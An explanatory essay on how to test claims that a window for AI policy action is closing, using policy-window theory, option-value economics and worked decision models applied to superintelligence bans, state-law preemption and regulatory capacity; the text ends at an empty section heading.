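# When are claims that an AI window of opportunity is closing actually true?

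## What a closing-window claim says and how to make it checkable

A closing-window claim holds that an action possible now will soon be impossible, much harder or much less effective. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the action may be a law, a company's safety practice, a treaty or a research programme. Some of these claims are plainly true. For example, once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people have copies that the developer cannot recall. Other claims are little more than requests to hurry. Campaigners for and against strict rules both make closing-window claims, sometimes about the same legislature in the same year, so the urgency of a claim is a poor guide to its truth.

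Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. In a September 2026 TIME essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti urged them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Business groups have been just as urgent about state AI laws. Neil Bradley (2025), chief policy officer of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked Congress for a "national learning period" during which states could not write their own AI rules. Bradley argued that a patchwork of state laws would otherwise slow American firms down, and that the path the country takes "today" will decide whether it keeps its technological lead.

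A third claim concerns policymakers' attention. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, and in June it released a scaled-back version called Claude Fable 5. That summer an AI safety advocate argued online that Fable 5 had opened a brief window in which policymakers would listen. The advocate said policymakers were still worrying about the wrong risks, and campaigners had to explain the danger of losing control of AI before interest faded.

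Congress could not easily satisfy everyone here. Miotti wants a sweeping new prohibition, while Bradley wants fewer rules for now and time to think. The advocate wants to influence what officials believe before turning to any particular bill.

### Terms

A few words recur whenever people argue about windows, and most of them have a counterpart in ordinary life.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
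|---|---|---|
| Closing-window claim | A claim that an action possible now will soon be impossible, or much dearer or less effective | "Book today, the fare goes up at midnight" |
| Policy window | A short period in which political attention makes a new law or agreement possible | After a car hits a child, the council funds a crossing it had refused for years |
| Path dependence | The dependence of later outcomes on earlier choices, even after the reasons for those choices have gone | A street bends around a pond that somebody filled in a century ago |
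| Lock-in | Path dependence so strong that leaving the chosen path is impossible or prohibitively costly | A country's railway gauge: a new width means new track and new trains everywhere |
| Switching cost | What it takes to replace an arrangement once it is in place | The afternoon it takes to move every direct debit to a new bank |
| Option value | The worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more | The extra that travellers pay for a refundable ticket |
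| Closing risk | The probability that a window closes within a stated period | A one-in-three chance that a flat sells before the weekend |
| Point of no return | The moment after which an action can no longer achieve its aim | The speed beyond which a plane cannot stop on the runway it has left |
| Reopening | The return of a lost opportunity, in the same or a weaker form | Next year's university admissions round, with fewer scholarships |
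| Lead time | The time between starting a piece of work and having a usable result | Two days in the fridge for a frozen turkey |
| Frontier AI | The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time | This season's fastest racing cars, which will be midfield before long |
| Compute | The processing power that developers use to train or run AI models | The oven space that limits how much bread a bakery can bake |
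| Open weights | Model parameters that a developer has published so that anyone can copy and run the model | A secret recipe in the morning paper |
| Preemption | A federal law's power to displace state laws on the same subject | A school-wide phone rule that overrides each teacher's own |

The standard account of policy windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on US federal health and transport policy. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, a disaster or a bad statistic turns a condition that officials had tolerated into one they feel they must fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration,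 the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A window opens when a change in the problem or political stream makes it possible to join all three, but someone with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called a "policy entrepreneur", has to join them.

Windows of this sort can close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or because they try, fail, and do not want to put more effort into it. They can also close because the event drops out of the news, the people in office change, or nobody has a workable proposal ready in time. Some windows open on a schedule, as when a programme comes up for renewal, and others are unpredictable.

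In Kingdon's account, windows come back, though perhaps after a long gap, so the claim that an AI window is closing does not imply that there will never be another. The account also covers only politics, and whether a treaty that inspectors could enforce in 2027 would still be enforceable in 2032 depends on chips and algorithms.

### The five parts of a claim

The first step in judging a closing-window claim is to rewrite it so that each of these has its own entry:

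1. The action: who is to do what.
2. The mechanism: what will close the window.
3. The date: by when it will close.
4. The loss: what nobody will be able to get back afterwards.
5. The case against waiting: why acting later, with more knowledge, would not do.

Specifying the action in a closing-window claim can be hard, because a phrase like "ban superintelligence" can cover more than one action. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills for such a ban in the United States and the United Kingdom, with Senator Bernie Sanders behind the American one. A critic in the libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that today's systems already have the traits the bill would forbid, judging by what its own sponsors say about them. If the critic is right, the bill would mean withdrawing products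 that people already rely on, which would have been easier before they came to rely on them. A ban that covered only systems nobody has built yet would have a different window.

The loss is where people most often confuse a closing window with an ordinary cost of delay. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Its chief economist, whom S&P Global (2025) quoted, urged Congress to "seize this rare policy lever". Take the figure at face value and spread it evenly, and a Congress that acted a year late would forgo about $60 billion. That is a lot of money, but nothing has closed: the remaining savings would still be there to collect. To turn the estimate into a closing-window claim, CCIA would have to add that state laws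 become harder to displace the longer they stand. (The $600 billion itself rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and what they gain from it, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).)

It is seldom obvious that waiting is futile, though most writers treat it as if it were. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warned that the chance to shape AI is "rapidly narrowing". It also warned that the EU's AI Act may have come too early and could tie institutions to a regulatory path that does not suit the technology. The two warnings are compatible, but anyone who makes both should list which rules are urgent and which should wait, rather than only call for "immediate, coordinated action".

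### What can close

"The window" may refer to any of five things, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

Political attention is the kind of window Kingdon described. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote of "a remarkable shift" in the AI debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, most noticeable among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. But in late September, with the Senate entering its last week before the midterm elections, News From The States (2026) judged in *'Dumbfounds us all': Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* that Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the vote, a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI. That window closed because Congress ran short of time, while there was still interest in the subject.

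A window can also close because a policy stops being technically feasible, even while everyone is paying attention. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Miotti argues that a ban is enforceable today because building powerful AI takes a large industrial process that outsiders can see. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, mostly to Nvidia's designs, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The data centres draw about as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite imagery. On Miotti's argument, the site a developer needs will shrink as algorithms improve and chips get more efficient, until it is too small to find.

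The Centre for Future Generations is less sure that this window is open. It accepts that satellites can locate a big data centre, but argues that the important work happens in software, and that an outside observer cannot tell whether the machines are training a harmless language model or something with military uses. If it is right, governments would first have to build the means of verification, and how long that takes matters as much as how fast data centres shrink.

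A window can also close in a third way, when the parties lose their willingness to bargain. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, soon after the midterms, argues that both sides have a reason to settle for modest regulation, because members of the incoming Congress want heavy regulation and a president who prefers a light touch can veto it. That opportunity has a deadline of January 2029, when both that Congress and the president's term end. States look less willing to bargain with each other. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly in September for "responsible pacing" of AI, and that within the hour President Trump had rejected "any attempt to construct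 a globalist scheme" to control it. Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for cooperation. A window that has not yet opened cannot be closing, and waiting might even help it open. The Centre for Future Generations suspects that serious cooperation may become possible only after an incident bad enough to force it.

Some closing-window claims concern the chance to set a precedent. In *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*, O'Bagy argued on behalf of the technology trade group TechNet that while Congress delays, foreign competitors shape standards that the United States "may later be forced to accept rather than write". A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised the states that have already legislated as "de-facto national standard-setters". Even the business coalition that asked the Senate for a moratorium agreed that state laws have this national effect. Its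 letter, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published, warned that companies would build one national product to satisfy the strictest states, so residents of other states would feel the effects too. A legislator in Sacramento can therefore still see an opportunity to set a precedent where O'Bagy sees Congress losing one.

Precedent windows can also have a start. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed how Congress has displaced state law in other fields and placed the "sweet spot" after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before state regulation is deeply entrenched. A preemption bill can therefore come too soon, so "by when" may need an earliest point as well as a latest one.

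The last element is the time needed to prepare. If the work takes long enough, the window may be about to close even when the deadline is years away, because the latest safe start is the deadline minus the lead time. In an earlier TIME essay, *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Miotti wrote that many experts expected superintelligence within five years, which gives a deadline of about November 2030. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. At that pace, work on a law would have to start before November 2027 for it to pass by the deadline, and that would leave no time for enforcement. According to Axios, in *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, recommends pushing the deadline back by delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready.

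### How it closes

The shape of the closing matters because it fixes what another month of delay costs.

With a sudden cut-off, waiting does no harm until the last day, as long as there is still time to finish the work, and after that day it is too late to act. The end of a congressional session is a cut-off for the bills still before it, and the release of a model's weights is a cut-off for anyone who hoped to keep that model contained. Someone who claims a cut-off should be able to name the event that will close the window.

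A claim that delay makes action steadily harder needs a rate, because any date would be artificial. O'Bagy makes this kind of claim, arguing that each month of delay means more state laws and more businesses that have adapted to them. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, or about eleven a month. Lobbyists sometimes quote the number of bills, as both Bradley and the coalition letter did, but only about one bill in nine became law. Nobody in this argument has estimated how much harder each additional law makes it for Congress to set a national rule. That could vary widely, since one Californian law on frontier AI might add a great deal of difficulty and eleven minor statutes about deepfakes almost none.

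Other opportunities come and go, such as public attention and friendly majorities. It helps to know how often they return and whether they return weaker. A person who misses one may do better to prepare for the next than to rush out something half-finished.

People switch between these shapes without noticing. An argument that "every month counts" (a slope) does not establish that it is "now or never" (a cliff).

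### The opening claims, rewritten

| Part | Miotti: ban superintelligence | Bradley: pause state AI laws | The attention claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | National bans, then a treaty with monitoring and sanctions | Congress suspends state AI rules while it writes national ones | Campaigners explain loss-of-control risk to policymakers |
| Mechanism | Cheaper, smaller computing makes monitoring impossible | Conflicting rules raise costs and divert money from investment | Interest in Fable 5 fades |
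| Date | "Within a few years" | Blank | Blank ("brief") |
| Loss | The ability to enforce a ban | US leadership in AI, with no measure of it | Partly blank: this moment, perhaps every later one |
| Why not wait | No technical means of control is in sight | Blank | Later warnings will be unclear, and they lead to laws only if someone has prepared the ground |
| What closes | Technical feasibility | The chance to set a precedent | Political attention |
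| Shape | Rising cost, perhaps ending in a cut-off | Rising cost | Comes and goes |

Miotti's claim is the most complete of these, but it combines two claims. The first is that monitoring might fail because computing gets cheap. The second is that superintelligence might arrive while monitoring still works, which would be a separate cut-off with its own date. A reader who doubts the first claim still has to assess the second.

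Adding some numbers to the monitoring story gives it a date. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times more efficient every year. Suppose that the first superintelligence needs a site drawing 1,000 megawatts, and that inspectors can reliably find any site drawing more than 50 megawatts. With the same chips and the same length of training run, the requirement falls to 333 megawatts after one year, 111 after two and 37 after three, so it drops below the detectable size during the third year. In general, the number of years this takes is log(starting size ÷ smallest detectable size) ÷ log(yearly gain). If the gain is 1.5 times a year, it takes more than seven years.

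Both power figures are invented, and the threefold gain may not hold for systems unlike today's. The starting size is the least certain number, because nobody knows what superintelligence would require. But the exercise shows what Miotti and a sceptic would have to argue about. They could test the forecast of "a few years" by agreeing to track the yearly efficiency gain and the smallest site that inspectors can find.

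Bradley's claim has more serious problems. Seventeen months after it appeared, the industry still lacked the national standard it wanted, following what Broadband Breakfast called "a run of setbacks". We can't tell whether Bradley was right about the consequences, because Bradley named no year and no measure of leadership, such as market share or the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The entry for waiting is even more of a problem. The essay treats only stopping the states as urgent, yet it praises Congress for acting "swiftly and decisively" on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a recent federal law, as proof that it can legislate when the stakes are high. If so, Congress could presumably step in later, once the damage from state laws was visible. The Carnegie Endowment's history lends some support to that, because Congress has often responded quickly when states have pushed too far too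 fast.

The attention claim is strongest on the question of waiting, where the other two are weakest. Its argument is that a crisis changes policy only if officials already understand what they are seeing, so someone has to explain it to them beforehand. This is consistent with Kingdon's account. The claim is weaker in describing attention as "brief". Fable 5 came out in June. In September heads of government were arguing about superintelligence at the United Nations, and in November Londono found members of the new Congress eager to regulate, so attention to AI had not faded in five months. An advocate could fairly answer that this was interest in cyberattacks or in AI generally, and that interest in loss of control is separate and more fragile. The advocate may be right. A version that could settle this would be, for instance, that fewer members of Congress will speak publicly about loss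 of control in the first half of 2027 than did in the second half of 2026, which anyone with access to the record could check by counting.

### Why the date and the mechanism matter most

A claim that a window is closing needs a date and a mechanism to be testable, though it can still be useful if other details are missing. Longe (2026), in *Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*, wrote that the window for a good federal AI law is "narrower than most people in Washington appreciate". If Congress passes nothing for three years and then passes a good law, Longe can say that Congress just got through a narrow window, and if Congress never passes one, Longe can say that it missed the window. Because the claim fits any outcome, it gives no information about what will happen. O'Bagy's "that opening may not last" has the same problem, since it is true of every opening.

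Strong language about the loss doesn't show how likely the window is to close soon. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, ended *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), an essay for the defence think tank RUSI, by warning that the chance to avoid extinction "will not be offered to us a second time". Because extinction is permanent, a great deal is at stake if the window closes. But a government deciding whether to spend this session or the next one on a ban also needs to know the closing risk, which is the probability that a ban possible this year will be out of reach the year after.

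A closing-window claim is still useful if it gives only a date or only a mechanism. A date alone ("it will be too late by 2028") can be scored, but only in 2028, when the score no longer helps anybody decide. If the claim gives only a mechanism, people have something to watch in the meantime. The best claims give both, along with a probability, because a speaker who puts the risk of closing at 70 per cent can be wrong once without being discredited and can build up a record over many such forecasts.

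Naming the mechanism, and not only a date, lets researchers test part of a closing-window claim even after people act on it. These claims are meant to make people act, and when they succeed, nobody sees whether the window would have closed. If governments ban superintelligence in 2027, nobody will learn in 2030 whether a later ban would have failed. Researchers could still measure how fast the computing needed for a given level of ability was falling, and check whether inspectors were finding smaller sites.

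## How to weigh acting now against waiting

Acting now can be a mistake even when a window really is closing, because the measure may turn out to be the wrong one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments could change a technology's course while it is young, but they know too little about its harms then to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

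*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Today everyone knows about the harms, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things too. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the effects of a new technology only become evident as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. These steps also make the technology hard to change.

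Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply, rather than expecting better forecasting to solve the dilemma. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect most of the remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes.

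Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge accepted, but Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy adds that if we knew nothing about the future, we would have no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other. But with most technologies we know something before it is too late to act, and a rough probability is then better than none.

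### A two-date model

Suppose a legislature can adopt a measure now or wait a year. The measure is right with probability p, in which case it brings a gain G, and otherwise it causes a loss L. Waiting reveals which, but it costs D in delayed benefit, and there is a closing risk h that the legislature can no longer act when the year is up. Then:

- Acting now is worth pG − (1−p)L.
- Waiting is worth (1−h)p(G−D).

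There is no L in the second line because a legislature that learns the measure is wrong drops it.

If p = 0.7, G = 100, L = 60 and D = 10, acting now is worth 70 − 18 = 52. Waiting is worth 63 if the window is certain to stay open, and 63(1−h) in general, so acting now is better only if h is above about 17.5 per cent. If the window stays open, waiting leaves the legislature 11 better off, because it avoids an expected loss of 18 from a mistake and gives up an expected 7 through delay. If the window closes, the legislature loses the whole 63, so the two options are equal when h is 11/63.

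The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Case | Acting now | Waiting | Acting wins if the closing risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 52 | 63(1−h) | 17.5% |
| The measure is easy to repeal, so L is 10 | 67 | 63(1−h) | Any level, even zero |
| A closed window has an even chance of reopening, for a gain of 70 | 52 | 63 − 38.5h | 29% |
| The measure is more doubtful, so p is 0.5 | 20 | 45(1−h) | 56% |
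| Waiting settles the question only half the time | 52 | 54(1−h) | 3.7% |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 52 | 45(1−h) | Any level, even zero |

If the legislature can repeal a bad measure before it does much damage, waiting prevents little harm. With L at 10, acting now is worth 67, which is more than waiting is worth even if the window is certain to stay open. Someone who wants quick action can therefore justify it by making the measure easier to undo, without showing that any window is closing.

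The case for waiting is stronger if a closed window might reopen. If the window closes, the legislature still has a 50 per cent chance of getting a weaker version of the measure later, worth 70 if the measure is right. That adds 0.5 × 0.7 × 70 = 24.5 to the expected value of missing the window and raises the break-even closing risk to about 29 per cent.

The last two rows matter most in practice, because people who ask for more time rarely say what they expect to learn. If the legislature learns nothing from a year of waiting, it faces the same gamble with a smaller payoff, and the expected value is 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 60 = 45, against 52 today. Waiting can't be the better choice in that case. (If the gamble is a bad one, the legislature should reject the measure rather than postpone it.) If there is an even chance that the year settles the question, waiting is worth 54 at best, and a 4 per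 cent risk of the window closing is enough to make acting now the better choice. So a request for delay should list what will be learned by the end of it.

These numbers are invented, and real disputes are often about p. With the starting values for G, L and D, a campaigner who is 90 per cent sure of a measure would adopt it at once, however likely the window is to close. A sceptic who gives the measure even odds would wait unless the window were more likely than not to close. The two could therefore agree about the window and still disagree about whether to act.

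### Turning a forecast into a closing risk

Forecasts about AI usually cover several years ("even odds within five years"), while the decision is usually whether to wait for one. If the risk is the same every year, the conversion is:

yearly closing risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

where P is the probability that the window closes within n years. Even odds within five years gives 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 13 per cent a year. (Dividing 50 by 5 gives 10 per cent, which is too low, because the risk in later years applies only to windows that have survived that long.)

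In the starting case, the chance of the window closing within a year is 13 per cent, below the threshold of 17.5, so waiting a year is slightly better than acting now, at about 55 against 52. Over two years the chance of closing rises to 24 per cent, and if each year of delay reduces the value by another 10, waiting is worth only about 42. The same forecast can therefore justify a one-year study but not a two-year one. To justify acting at once, a speaker would have to put the chance of closing within five years above about 62 per cent.

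The formula does not suit every window. When a window has a fixed cut-off, such as the end of a congressional session, the risk of it closing earlier is close to zero. If data centres shrink as Miotti describes, the risk starts low and climbs, so the first year of delay does less harm than the average year, and the third may be disastrous.

### The economics of irreversible choices

Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, starting with whether to develop wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop a natural area now or later, can't undo the development, and will learn more about the area's value in the meantime. They showed that the planner should count the lost chance to use that later knowledge against developing now, even if the planner isn't averse to risk.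 In the same year, Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their opening example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100 permanently, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $773, and the difference of $173 is option value. So the firm should wait, even though the factory would be profitable today.

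The firm in this example is sure to have the same opportunity next year. If a rival might take the site before then, building now is better once the chance of losing it exceeds about 22 per cent. People who cite option value as a reason to delay an AI law are assuming that the opportunity to pass it will last, which is what people who say the window is closing deny.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible policy

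*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. It models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly, starting where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up as confidence grows.

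In their worked example, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and costs an affected sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, their updating rule lowers the 20 per cent chance to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

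Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do is large. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, when growth is fast, a short delay takes away little of the total value of the future. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The paper also finds that companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and that a regulator could improve matters by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

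"Waiting" here means holding AI back, which may well require a law, whereas a senator who proposes to wait usually means delaying the law. Option value can support either one, since it favors restricting AI early if AI can do irreversible harm, but passing a law late if the law would be irreversible. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) makes the same point about pollution. A power station can't recover the money it spends on filters, but the pollution it emits without them also does permanent damage.

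In the two-date model, a law that is hard to repeal has a larger L. Harm that is hard to undo makes delay more harmful, which increases D. It also increases h if the technology becomes entrenched while the legislature waits. With the other starting values unchanged, acting now is better at any closing risk once D is above about 26. Saying "this is irreversible" therefore doesn't show whether to act or wait unless the speaker says what is irreversible and compares it with the alternative.

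Sometimes the comparison is easy. A rule requiring developers to report plans to publish a powerful model's weights could expire after two years, but publication is permanent, so there is little reason to delay the rule. A licensing system to stop shopping chatbots from misquoting prices can wait, because its agency and established licence-holders would make it hard to dismantle. A worldwide ban on superintelligence is a hard case, because its supporters fear a permanent loss of control and its opponents fear giving up enormous benefits for as long as the ban lasts. People who argue from irreversibility often guess how long laws last when they could look at the evidence.

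### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how few use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) shows how much depends on this assumption. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI in the real world.

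Suppose an AI product brings a benefit of 10 a year but has a 40 per cent chance of also doing 30 of damage a year. On average it loses 2 a year, so a regulator who could learn nothing more would refuse it. Now suppose a year on the market would reveal whether it is harmful. The average loss in the first year is still 2. In the second year, the regulator withdraws the product if it is harmful and keeps it if it is safe. The 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 is worth 6, which makes the two-year total 4, so the regulator should allow the release. If nobody can withdraw the product, the average loss is 2 in both years, and the regulator should refuse a full release.

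Gans works through the combinations and asks whether the prospect of learning should make a regulator allow more AI use in the first period, or less:

| How regulators learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From real-world use | More | Less if they start out optimistic; if pessimistic, sometimes more |
| From lab work | No difference | Less if they start out optimistic; if pessimistic, no difference |

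A pessimistic regulator may allow some irreversible use because the information from a small release can justify it. Lab tests work best when their results carry over outside the lab, as they do for many physical products. Gans doubts that they can reveal how people will change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a lab test of a tutoring system may miss what happens when students lose the motivation to do their own work or find new ways to learn.

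A limited release is a compromise between acting now and waiting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule with two stages. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited group of users, and then uses the results to approve the system or have it withdrawn. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society. Such a tax has little effect on a developer who thinks harm is nearly impossible, and the regulator can't correct for that without knowing what the developer believes.

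When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. They also point to "sandboxes", in which companies try out products on a limited number of customers, and note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted them since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015. In their model, though, an AI system's short-run effects can differ from its long-run effects, so a clean test reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

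People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, or by holding it steady as time passes, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning at once. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far a company may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result for a regulator who doesn't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's.

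Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies that offer this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters for waiting because the two-date model assumes that a legislature will adopt a measure once it learns the measure is right. If the legislature might back down, or a company could persuade it not to act, then waiting is worth less than 63(1−h), and the speaker should add the chance of inaction to the closing risk.

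Koh and Sanguanmoo quote a very early closing-window claim from the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1872 wanted the progress of machines "jealously watched, and checked while we can still check it". They also discuss the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In hindsight they judge the letter premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. That is stronger evidence against the letter's forecast than against the decision to call for a pause. A measure with a 70 per cent chance of being right will look wrong afterwards three times in ten, and the signatories could fairly ask what odds anyone should have given in 2023.

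Learning by doing applies to laws too. Waiting may reveal how dangerous AI is, but someone has to try a reporting rule to find out whether it produces useful reports. During Bradley's "national learning period", Congress would learn more about AI, but the states would stop finding out which AI laws work. That pause might do little harm if Congress is mainly unsure about the technology, but it would remove Congress's best source of evidence if the uncertainty is about what to put in the law.

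### Paying to keep the window open

Besides adopting a measure now or simply waiting, a legislature can spend money to make waiting safer or more informative. Suppose that the risk of the window closing in the starting case is 30 per cent. Waiting is then worth 44, compared with 52 for acting now. If preparation would cut the risk to 5 per cent, waiting would be worth almost 60 before subtracting the cost of preparing, so preparing is the best choice as long as it costs less than about 8.

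*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses the same choice for a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a small pilot, or wait. Tewari works for a venture capital firm and the paper is about business, but two of its results apply here too. More uncertainty about the future makes piloting and waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of committing at once. A pilot is better than waiting only if the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Tewari also cites a warning from the management literature that a staged decision counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a genuine decision to make.

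The most ambitious proposal of this kind for AI is *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and put great effort into being able to regulate well later. Their argument has four premises.

The first premise is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. Winter and Bullock don't defend this premise, and their argument requires only the possibility. A reader who is sure such AI won't arrive by then has no reason to follow the argument further.

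Detailed rules may miss their target because nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, what they will put at risk or which remedies will work. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to fix the threshold.

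The third premise is that governments will end up overseeing any technology this powerful that has military uses. Winter and Bullock observe that even firm believers in free markets don't want a free market in nuclear weapons. If regulation is coming anyway, companies should want it to be competent, because a government caught unprepared is likely to regulate clumsily and harshly. A libertarian could accept government oversight of weapons and still deny that this justifies oversight of AI in general.

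The last premise is that governments need years to build the ability to regulate. They have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and give agencies the right legal powers. If they start only when the danger is unmistakable, Winter and Bullock warn, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". This claim gives a reason the window would close but no date, and all the essay's urgency comes from it. If an agency could hire its staff in six months, there would be no need to start now. "Years" could mean two or ten, and the essay would be stronger with an estimate based on how long comparable agencies took.

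Winter and Bullock derive from these premises a programme that costs taxpayers money but costs companies very little. Developers would report to the government on their most capable models, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Governments would test models themselves, pay enough to attract experts and help companies guard their model weights against theft. To show how small the reporting burden could be, they cite a rule, proposed by the Biden administration and dropped by its successor, that would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

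The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the budget. They would have governments spend almost without limit, arguing that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is still worth funding if it has a 5 per cent chance of helping. This is one answer to Croy's question about how much flexibility to buy, but the same reasoning would support nearly any precaution. Winter and Bullock themselves reject it when others use the risk of extinction to argue for strict rules, replying that the benefits of AI may be just as vast. Their defence is that they would risk only public money, while strict rules put innovation at risk. But they also call for unlimited political capital, which is much scarcer than money. By their own count, Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

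Winter and Bullock apply the same caution to preemption, holding opponents of regulation to the standard they set for its supporters. A broad ban on state rules is hard to undo, so they think it too should wait until Congress knows more. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to follow it with a federal law. They want Congress to decide on a federal approach first and then displace the state laws that conflict with it.

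#### Objections from people who want no new rules

Some libertarians argue that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. In the two-date model, this would mean that preparing to regulate raises the chance that a government adopts a bad measure. Winter and Bullock concede that they can't rule this out, but reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies and that most of the powers they propose are for gathering information. They left out broader emergency powers because they had seen the US government use such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute.

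That reply is partly convincing, since it is hard to oppress anyone with a whistleblower law, but it is weaker on whether agencies will stay competent. Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July, and one reader pointed to a Supreme Court ruling from the week before that lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader expected the ruling to make it very difficult to build up an expert staff. If so, the government might create an option to act later but lose the staff it needs to use it.

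Others would leave the work to private bodies that set standards and inspect companies. Winter and Bullock like the idea but point out that the leading proposals all rely on a capable public office to license the inspectors. They add that an industry group can't force a reckless company to obey.

#### Objections from people who want strict rules now

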